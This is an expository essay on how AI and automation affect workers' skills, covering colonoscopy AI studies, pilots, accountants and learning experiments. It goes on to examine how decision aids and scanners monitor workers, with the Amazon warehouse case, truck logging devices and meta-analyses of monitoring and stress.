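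## Skills lost and skills never learned

Timing the same jobs with and without AI shows how the tool affects the work in the short term, but not how years of using it affect the worker. Experienced workers may lose skills, and beginners may never acquire them. Researchers who want to show deskilling among experienced workers have to compare how well people worked before the tool arrived with how well the same people work without it now. Those who want to show that the tool keeps beginners from learning have to compare beginners who trained with it and beginners who trained without it.

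### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983, Bainbridge gave reasons to expect both problems. She was writing about automated industrial plants, where an operator watched the system and had to take over when something went wrong.

She argues first that physical skills fade without practice, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level by hand quickly and smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After years of watching an automatic system, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. Operators' knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they often use.

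The operator usually has to use these weakened skills when something is wrong with the process, so she needs to take unusual actions and be more skilled than on an average day. She also needs a lighter workload than usual, but because she is out of practice, she has to correct her own clumsy adjustments as well as deal with the fault. If a reading swings, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is failing or she has misjudged her last adjustment. She also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator who takes over after a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

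Finally, Bainbridge argued that the next generation of operators would lack the skills of the first. The people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had mostly run them by hand before, so they still had skills to draw on. She doubted that lessons could replace that experience, because people understand and remember this kind of knowledge only if they use it and see the results. If she was right, a plant could run safely for years after automation and then become more dangerous as its first operators retired, even if the equipment stayed the same.

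She recommended that operators practice, either by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted them to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice in ordinary work.

Bainbridge cited studies showing that experienced operators control a process better than beginners, but none that followed the same operators through years of monitoring. Researchers have to measure how fast people lose such skills, and whether they lose them at all in jobs unlike plant control.

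### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a survey of US health workers that Lenharo (2026) reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the clinical evidence, found only one study that had directly measured such a loss.

That study concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Quality is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021. From then on, the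 date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
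|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients they examined on days without AI, instead of 145.

Whether the AI appears to help or harm depends on the baseline. A trial that compared only AI-on and AI-off days would show detection about 3 points higher with the AI on. But detection with the AI on was about 3 points lower than before the AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit randomised trials have found for colonoscopy AI may reflect a decline among doctors in the comparison group, who also use AI on other days.

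But the detection rate with the AI on is also a reason to doubt that deskilling is the whole explanation. An earlier trial of the same software found a relative increase in detection of about 20%, which would have raised these doctors' rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Their rate with the AI on was only 25.3%. Doctors who had stopped searching carefully might well do worse with or without the AI, but so would doctors whose patients had fewer adenomas.

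The patients in the second period differed from those in the first. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were a little younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60, the researchers still found a decline, with an odds ratio of 0.69, meaning that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period. However, they did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for changes in the kind of patient they saw.

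Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised workload as an objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. But the screening examinations had stopped, and the doctors may have swapped one kind of colonoscopy for another, which weakens the objection. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped settle the matter.

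The decline also varied by centre, with detection falling by 12 points from 39.7% at the centre with the highest initial rate and by much less at centres that started at 22% or 23%. Perhaps the best doctors had the most skill to lose, but an unusually high rate over three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if skill hasn't changed.

Osmani also doubted that anyone could have a skill for 27 years and lose it in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggest something similar, that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A missed adenoma is just as dangerous to the patient whether the doctor couldn't see it or didn't look hard enough, but a doctor can probably correct a habit faster than she can relearn a skill.

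In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) objected to the word "deskilling" on other grounds. They prefer "skill reallocation", because a doctor who lets the AI spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. On this view, the change is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The study could not test this. It found no change in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these were too rare for a precise estimate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to the letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

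Yuichi Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

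| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval includes a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

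Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in timing may explain why the two results differ. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, and the study measured them while they were still used to it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any effect may have worn off. If so, the Polish result is a better guide to what happens when a hospital's AI fails for a day, and the Norwegian result is a better guide to what happens when a hospital stops using AI.

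Other explanations are possible. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors even when it was on, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which a less careful doctor might be most likely to miss. The inexperienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, so normal improvement with practice could have hidden some harm.

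Together, the two studies make it plausible that doctors search less well on days without an AI they have come to expect, but they do not show that using AI for a few months causes a lasting loss of ability.

### Pilots and accountants

Pilots have used automation for much longer. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann published a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. This supports Bainbridge's view that long experience does not protect an unused skill. However, the study compared different pilots instead of following the same ones over time, and long-haul pilots lack practice partly because they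 make fewer landings, which the autopilot does not cause.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their manual skills rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with the mental parts of the job, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If this result holds generally, checking pilots' manual skills is not enough, because they may have lost the ability to navigate.

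Office workers can lose knowledge in this way too. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT service firm whose managers withdrew a program for fixed-asset accounting, the bookkeeping for long-lived property such as buildings and machines. The program was not AI, and it had seemed to work well. According to Lenharo, the accountants had used it for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, Tapani Rinta-Kahila says that the accountants could not complete the work without the program, and that this caused major problems for clients.

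Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues argue in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later analysis of the case, that reliance on the program made both the workers and the firm complacent. People became less aware of what the program was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and assessed its output less carefully. Each of these makes the others harder to notice. An accountant who no longer understands a calculation can't judge whether the result is right, and as long as the results look right, she has no reason to brush up her knowledge. Workers and managers may not realise that any skills have been lost.

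This is a case study of one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived. The program was in use for more than a decade, so some staff had probably joined after it arrived and had never done the work without it. Forgetting a skill and never learning it look the same to a client, but retraining someone who once knew the job may be much quicker than teaching someone who never did.

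### Beginners who learn with AI

Researchers can run proper experiments on learning, because a skill that takes an hour to pick up fits into a laboratory session. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 mostly junior software engineers on Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two features with it, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that would produce the correct code if asked. All of them then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

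Engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work, describes this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter. The engineers with AI learned less and finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Those who worked without AI had made more mistakes during the task, including mistakes about how Trio works, and had to fix them on their own. The researchers think this is how they learned to debug. If so, the assistant hindered learning by preventing mistakes. It also left its users furthest behind in the skill they would most need to check an AI's code.

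People used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. The researchers used screen recordings to sort 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
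| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%. The higher-scoring group did roughly as well as the engineers without AI, and most of them took no longer. So half of the AI users seem to have learned as much as they would have without AI.

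The other half might not have done so even if they had asked better questions, because people chose how to use the assistant, and stronger programmers may be both more inclined to ask about concepts and more likely to do well on a quiz. The groups were also tiny. The quiz came immediately after the task, so the trial cannot show whether engineers who go on using Trio for a year would catch up.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a school experiment that controlled what kind of help students got. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher explained a topic, students practised it, and then they took an exam on similar problems with no help. During practice, some students had only their books and notes. Others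 also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students with only books, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students who had practiced without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them.

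Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that most students with GPT Base asked it for the answer. It was right only 51% of the time, and students copied its mistakes. They may have learned less because they didn't work through the problems themselves, or because about half of the solutions they saw were wrong. Comparing them with students who used GPT Tutor doesn't show which, because the researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and also told it to give hints. Testing a more accurate model that still gave answers would separate the two explanations. Current models make far fewer errors in school mathematics, so if wrong solutions caused most of the harm, the harm should now be smaller.

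Students did not notice the harm. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated their exam results. The developers in METR's study similarly misjudged their speed. A school or firm therefore cannot rely on learners to report the problem. GPT Tutor, the safer of the two, more than doubled practice scores but did not raise exam scores.

Later trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. Liu and colleagues found that AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 participants. Fan and colleagues gave 117 people an essay task and found that ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned. In a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access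 to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of this gain remained a week later.

The trials that look at how people used the AI mostly agree that its effects varied with the kind of help people got. In Liu's trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's, people who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. Like the engineers, these people chose how to use the AI. Bastani's students did not choose between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, so their results are better evidence that the kind of help makes a difference, though they don't show which feature of the tutor was responsible.

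### What customer-service agents learned

The best evidence that people can learn from an AI at work comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). It followed 5,172 customer support agents at a software company as the company gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies during text chats. Agents could ignore or edit the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them. With the AI, they resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

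After two months, new agents with the AI resolved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. This alone does not show that the new agents had learned, because they might have been copying the AI's suggestions. If so, they should have fallen back to their old rate whenever the AI stopped working.

The AI sometimes stopped working, for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to see how agents performed without it, and found no sign that they did worse than before they had the AI. An agent hit by an outage after one month with the AI handled chats about as fast as she had before getting it. After three months, she handled them faster. Agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, but those who had often departed from them did not.

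Following advice closely was therefore associated with more learning here, but with less in the coding and mathematics experiments. The kind of work may explain the difference. A support agent who tries a suggested reply soon sees how the customer responds and can use what worked in many similar conversations, whereas a student who copies a solution gets no feedback until the exam. The AI had also learned from the chats of the company's best agents, so its suggestions gave newcomers examples of good work.

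The outage evidence has weaknesses, which the researchers acknowledge. Outages were rare and did not occur at random, and during them the researchers could measure only how long chats lasted, not whether the customer's problem was solved. The estimated improvement was also larger during outages (15% to 25%) than when the AI was working (10% to 15%). Taken literally, this would mean that agents worked faster without the AI than with it. More likely, outages coincided with easier chats, which would make agents appear to have learned more than they did.

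The agents also kept practising, because the AI gave no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats even when it was working normally. These chats resemble the regular spells of manual control that Bainbridge recommended, although nobody planned them for that purpose. The agents might have learned less from an AI that made suggestions in every chat.

The same tool could teach beginners while making the most skilled agents less careful. The skilled agents followed its suggestions more over time, although the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may see little point in writing their best answer when an adequate one is already on the screen. If that continued, the company would also lose the good examples the AI learned from.

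Some medical trainees seem to have benefited too. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. But the study used past records of only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could easily account for the result.

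### When a skill can safely disappear

Even where deskilling occurs, it may not be harmful. People have given up many skills, such as doing long division by hand, without regret. Penttinen, who studied the accountants with Rinta-Kahila, agrees in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations must let go of obsolete skills to benefit from new technology. Budzyń's critics made a similar point, drawing a comparison with calculators and autopilots.

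A common example is laparoscopic gallbladder removal, in which surgeons work through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. When surgeons began using this method, some worried that trainees would no longer learn to do the operation through a large incision. Patients recover faster from laparoscopy, and few people would now put most of them through open surgery to keep surgeons in practice.

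The surgeons who worried about losing skill in open surgery had a point. In a small share of laparoscopic operations, heavy inflammation, scarring or bleeding forces the surgeon to switch to open surgery. These are the difficult cases, and a younger surgeon may have done few open operations of any kind. This is the problem Bainbridge described, in which people practise a skill less on average but need it for harder tasks. Laparoscopy was worth adopting anyway because so many patients benefit from it, but open surgery has become a rare skill that hospitals still need.

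The objection is sound if the tool is always available and its output doesn't need checking. Both conditions roughly hold for an office worker with a calculator. Skill at mental arithmetic would hardly ever change her results, so losing it does her almost no harm.

If a tool is sometimes unavailable, the cost depends on how often and on which cases. The invented radiologist from the start got 800 of 1,000 scans right before her aid arrived and 860 with it, but only 760 without it after two years. If *u* is the share of scans she has to read without the aid, she breaks even with her old self when:

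60 × (1 − *u*) = 40 × *u*

*u* = 0.6

By this count the aid is worth having unless it is unavailable for more than 60% of scans, so occasional outages are no reason to reject it. But Bainbridge would expect the scans she reads alone to be the ones where an error does most damage. If errors on those scans do ten times as much harm, the break-even share falls to 60 ÷ (60 + 400), or about 13%. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist who commented on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre, says a cyber-attack could suddenly make a hospital's AI unavailable. An attack could affect every doctor at once, so none of them could get help from a colleague with a working system.

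The calculation also assumes that she will keep getting 860 right with the aid as her own skill declines. That is reasonable only if the aid needs no checking. Otherwise she relies on her own skill to notice its errors, and losing that skill lowers her results on ordinary days as well. Penttinen similarly argues that skill erosion becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to respond if the automation fails. A firm can remove the problem by making the automation dependable enough to need no checking or by keeping people who can check it, but the accountants' firm had done neither.

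A skill may also be worth keeping because people need it to learn something else. Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience. They may not need to if AI becomes able to write and check code reliably without them. But a firm that still expects its senior programmers to judge an AI's work will eventually have to replace them, and today's senior programmers learned by writing code themselves. As in Bainbridge's plants, the shortage of skilled people would appear only after the current ones had retired.

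Regular practice is the obvious way to keep a skill that still matters. In a 2013 alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. Bastani and colleagues describe the agency's advice more strongly, as saying that pilots should minimise their use of autopilot. In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. But doctors who practise without the AI on real patients may miss growths that it would have caught. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred on days when the AI was off.

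## Decision aids that monitor their users

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of how well each doctor does with and without AI, which requires a hospital to log what its doctors do. The hospital may already have this log, because a decision aid needs data about the work to help with it. Software that shows a radiologist its marks can also store when she opened the scan, what she decided and how long she took. From these entries, a manager can work out her speed, how often she agrees with the aid and when she overrides it. Zuboff noticed in the 1980s that computers produce such records as a by-product. Researchers depend on them too, and needed one to work out how often the customer-support agents followed their AI's suggestions.

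Such a log measures agreement better than accuracy. A manager can count overrides the same day but may wait years to learn whether a woman had cancer. The invented radiologist who got 860 of 1,000 scans right with her aid agreed with it on 900 of them, 830 where it was right and 70 where it was wrong. If she did as well as she used to on the scans it misreads, she would get 900 right but agree with it on only 860. A manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would rate her lower even though she had become more accurate.

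### From a scanner to an appraisal

In Amazon's French warehouses, records of this kind fed into workers' appraisals. Workers use handheld scanners, which let the company track each item through preparation and distribution. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon said the scanners also supplied 43 quality indicators. One of them, the "Stow Machine Gun", signalled an error when a worker storing items scanned one less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The alert could be useful to the worker, because someone moving that fast may have misplaced something. But the tool also showed her supervisor the time of each scan, how many items she had scanned in the past hour, her working time and any interruptions.

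If a scanner sent nothing for more than ten minutes, the system recorded "idle time". Amazon said that this usually meant a technical problem, a worker who had not mastered the task and needed support, or an excessive unauthorised break. The entry looks the same in each case, so a supervisor has to ask to find out the reason. Amazon kept the indicators for 31 days. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* lists Amazon's stated purposes, which included advising and reassigning workers, planning the work and evaluating performance. A scan that located a parcel could therefore be used as evidence in an appraisal, which in most firms can affect a worker's pay or job.

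In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, fined Amazon €32 million, partly because of three of these indicators. It considered them excessive for the company's aims, according to *Employee monitoring*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board. Amazon replied that it measured idle time to find problems in the supply chain, not to control every movement. SecurityWeek reported that Amazon would nevertheless switch off the speed alert and raise the idle threshold to 30 minutes.

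Two years later, France's highest administrative court decided that the three indicators were lawful after all. The speed alert covered only one kind of task and served to catch errors, and the idle-time indicator counted only pauses of ten minutes or more. But the court agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had not justified keeping every indicator for 31 days, and it set the fine at €15 million.

The case depended on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, under which an employer needs a legitimate reason to collect data about its workers and may keep no more than that reason requires. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists employee monitoring as one of the three main subjects of the French authority's 2025 sanctions. Some US states require much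 less. DMEC's *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring* mentions laws in Connecticut, Delaware and New York that require employers to notify workers of electronic monitoring. Notifying workers that a log exists doesn't limit what an employer can conclude from it.

### The truck driver's logbook

The US limits how many hours truck drivers may drive, because tired drivers cause crashes. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. A federal rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (Federal Register, 2015), required nearly all of them to switch to a device that is much harder to manipulate. The requirement took effect on 18 December 2017, and the Department of Transportation expected it to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

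Karen Levy, a lawyer and sociologist, first visited a truck stop after hearing a radio report about digital enforcement of the rules on truckers' hours, as she explained in Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022). She also visited trade shows and law offices while researching *Data Driven*, her book on the industry. She found that the device used to track drivers' hours soon did far more than that. In *Labor Under Many Eyes*, Levy compares the rule requiring the device to a law requiring every worker to own a phone that makes calls. Because hardly anyone sells a phone that only makes calls, the law would in practice require smartphones.

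Companies that had to buy a logging device often got it as part of a "fleet management system". These systems can record a driver's speed and fuel use, and whether the driver overrides the mapping software by leaving its recommended route. Some include cameras that check the driver's eyelids for signs of tiredness. Insurers and firms that sell overnight parking also want the data. Levy calls this "surveillance interoperability", meaning that governments, employers and other companies can all build on the same device for different goals. Regulators knew that many firms would buy the fuller systems, and based some of their estimates of costs and benefits on those systems.

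Many drivers told Levy that monitors in the cab made them feel like criminals or children. Experienced drivers objected most, and she argues that some of the safest left the job as a result. She was surprised to find that companies sometimes encouraged drivers to get around the rules, because they wanted both fast deliveries and a clean record. Fieldwork like this is good at uncovering motives that logs don't record, but it doesn't measure how many drivers left or what happened to safety overall.

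Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, measured the effects on safety using four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier served as a control group. Among carriers with a single truck, which the rule affected most, violations of the hours rules fell by 43%, but violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

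The raw counts look worse. In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the three researchers report that independent drivers' unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 to 356 a week (43%) and their crashes rose by 11.6%. A university press release, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, repeats the 11.6%, but that figure only compares weekly crashes in 2018 with those in 2017, so more freight or more small carriers could also have raised it. After adjusting for both, the researchers were confident only that small carriers' crashes had not fallen relative to large carriers' crashes.

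Their explanation is that most of these drivers are paid by how much they haul. A driver who can no longer cheat on his hours loses income unless he drives the same distance in less time. If so, an inspector with perfect paper records might have had the same effect, and being watched was not the cause in itself. The rule made drivers' hours much easier to check but left their pay dependent on how much they hauled. Levy would change the pay, since drivers who earned a decent income for the hours they worked would have less reason to speed or drive when tired.

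### How much stress monitoring causes

The drivers' complaints concern a different harm from crashes. Someone who feels constantly watched can be worse off even if she does her job as well as before. Nearly 80% of organisations use some form of electronic monitoring, according to *Evidence-based recommendations for employee performance monitoring* (Tomczak, Lanzo and Aguinis, 2018).

The table gives the average correlation between being monitored and each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals, from two meta-analyses. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a conference paper, drew on 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) used 70 samples.

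| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |

Both found more stress among monitored workers and no clear overall change in performance. They searched much the same literature, however, so their results are not fully independent.

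A correlation can range from −1 to 1, and 0.11 is small. Suppose an employer monitors half of its 200 workers, and count the more stressed half of all 200 as "stressed". With a correlation of 0.11, about 54 of the 100 monitored workers would be stressed, compared with 46 of the 100 others. With a correlation of 0.19, it would be about 58 and 42. Most of the variation in stress between workers would be unrelated to monitoring, but a few extra stressed people in every hundred matters in a large workforce.

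Siegel and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation with stress varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If these differences follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with less stress in about a quarter of settings like those studied, and the correlation would be above 0.29 in about a sixth. The near-zero average for performance could likewise combine workplaces where monitoring improves performance with others where it reduces performance.

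It is less certain that monitoring causes the stress. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.00 between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies, which nearly always assign people to be monitored or not. The correlation was 0.16 in field studies, but most of these compared people already in monitored and unmonitored jobs. The researchers suspect that laboratory studies underestimate the effect, which is plausible, since one such study had students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But as they also point out, simple, repetitive jobs are easier to monitor and give workers less autonomy, so some of the stress in the field studies may come from the jobs rather than the monitoring.

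Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used are from 2009 or earlier, and field research on monitoring has concentrated on call centres. This research is therefore weak evidence about an AI assistant that records what a doctor or an office worker does with its advice. Such an assistant might be less stressful than the monitoring already studied because it also helps the user, or more stressful because it records judgements as well as keystrokes.

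### When monitoring is useful

The case for monitoring is strongest where it protects someone. Logging devices reduced violations of the hours rules, and a location sensor can help rescuers find a worker after an accident. Supporters also argue that records make appraisals fairer than a supervisor's impressions do. A record of idle time could show that a new worker needs help. A hospital also needs records of what a decision aid advised and what its radiologists did to find out whether they follow the aid's mistakes. Using these records to correct the software or the training could protect patients without anyone scoring individual doctors.

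Whether workers accept monitoring depends partly on how their employer does it. Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where employers told workers more about the monitoring (a correlation of 0.24) and where workers had more control over it (also 0.24). More invasive monitoring went with worse attitudes (−0.17) and, in six samples, with worse performance (−0.22). Stress was higher with every kind of monitoring that had enough studies to analyze. Openness about monitoring may reduce resentment without reducing stress, but too few studies had measured the effect of openness on stress to be sure.

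The employer's stated purpose for monitoring might matter too. In Ravid and colleagues' analysis, monitoring for safety or administration correlated with better performance of people's main tasks (about 0.2). Monitoring for appraisal or profit had a smaller positive correlation (0.08), and monitoring with no stated purpose had no detectable correlation (−0.05). However, the confidence intervals overlap, and Siegel and colleagues found no such pattern.

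There is less evidence for using monitoring to coach workers than one might expect. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 where it did not. Job satisfaction was also clearly lower with feedback. This doesn't show that helpful feedback is stressful, because the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, and "feedback" also includes telling a worker she is behind her target. Neither meta-analysis had enough studies to show how monitoring used only for workers' development affects stress.

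There is also little evidence that monitoring prevents misconduct in general. Monitored workers reported slightly more counterproductive behaviour (0.09), such as loafing or wasting the employer's resources. They may be retaliating against an employer that seems to distrust them, or employers may monitor more closely where misconduct is already a problem.

### Workers behind a curtain

People may also do worse work when someone is watching, even if they want to do well. Bernstein found this in a field experiment at a Chinese electronics factory (*The Transparency Paradox*, 2012). The factory had open lines so that managers could see the work and learn from it. Students who worked on the lines for him discovered that operators had quicker methods than the official ones and hid them whenever a manager came near. One operator said that this way "management sees what they want to see". The operators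 earned a flat rate per shift, so they had no financial reason to be faster. They hid their methods because explaining an improvement took time and managers wanted data that the operators didn't have.

Bernstein had planned to make the lines more visible. But when the factory hung a curtain between two lines for his experiment, an operator said they could be much more productive with curtains all the way round, so he tested her idea instead. He randomly chose two of 16 lines, each with a day shift and a night shift, and had them work behind curtains for five months.

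Average output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the other lines went from 219 to 218. Bernstein describes the gain as up to 10–15%. When he adjusted for differences between individual lines and days, it was about 15 to 17 units an hour, or 7% to 8%. The night shift also improved, even though it thought the curtains were there for the day shift, which makes it less likely that people worked harder because they knew they were in an experiment. The main weakness is that only two lines had curtains, so something peculiar to those two could have affected the result.

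The curtains hid how the operators worked, but the factory's information system still counted their output every hour, which is how Bernstein could measure the gain. Because the operators did better while the system still tracked their results, the experiment is evidence only against watching how people work.

An override log is closer to watching someone's methods, because it records each time a radiologist used her own judgement. If she expects to defend every override, she might accept a mark she thinks is wrong, much as the operators went back to the slower official method when a manager walked past. Neither Bernstein's experiment nor the trucking study tested this, and the meta-analyses report performance in general, not how people respond to wrong advice. A hospital could test it by telling a random half of its radiologists that managers will see their overrides, then comparing how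 often the two halves follow the software when it is wrong.

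## How organisations narrow the judgement of people who use decision aids

An employer can discourage a radiologist from overruling software without forbidding it. She may know that managers will see her overrides, and the employer also decides how long an override takes, who has to approve it and what happens to her if it turns out badly.

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed research on how employers use algorithms to control workers and found six methods. Employers direct work by recommending some actions and restricting others, evaluate it by recording and rating what workers do, and discipline workers by replacing or rewarding them. Any of these methods can make officially optional advice binding in practice.

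The mildest way to direct someone is a default, which takes effect unless they change it. If a hospital's ordering system fills in the dose that an aid recommends, a doctor can accept it with one click but needs several to enter a different one. Restricting goes further, because it takes away what a worker needs to disagree. Uber's system didn't show drivers where a passenger was going until they had accepted the ride, so they could hardly judge whether it would pay.

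Time limits have a similar effect. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims that a program had flagged, over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. If the figure is right, the doctors' review was a formality, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

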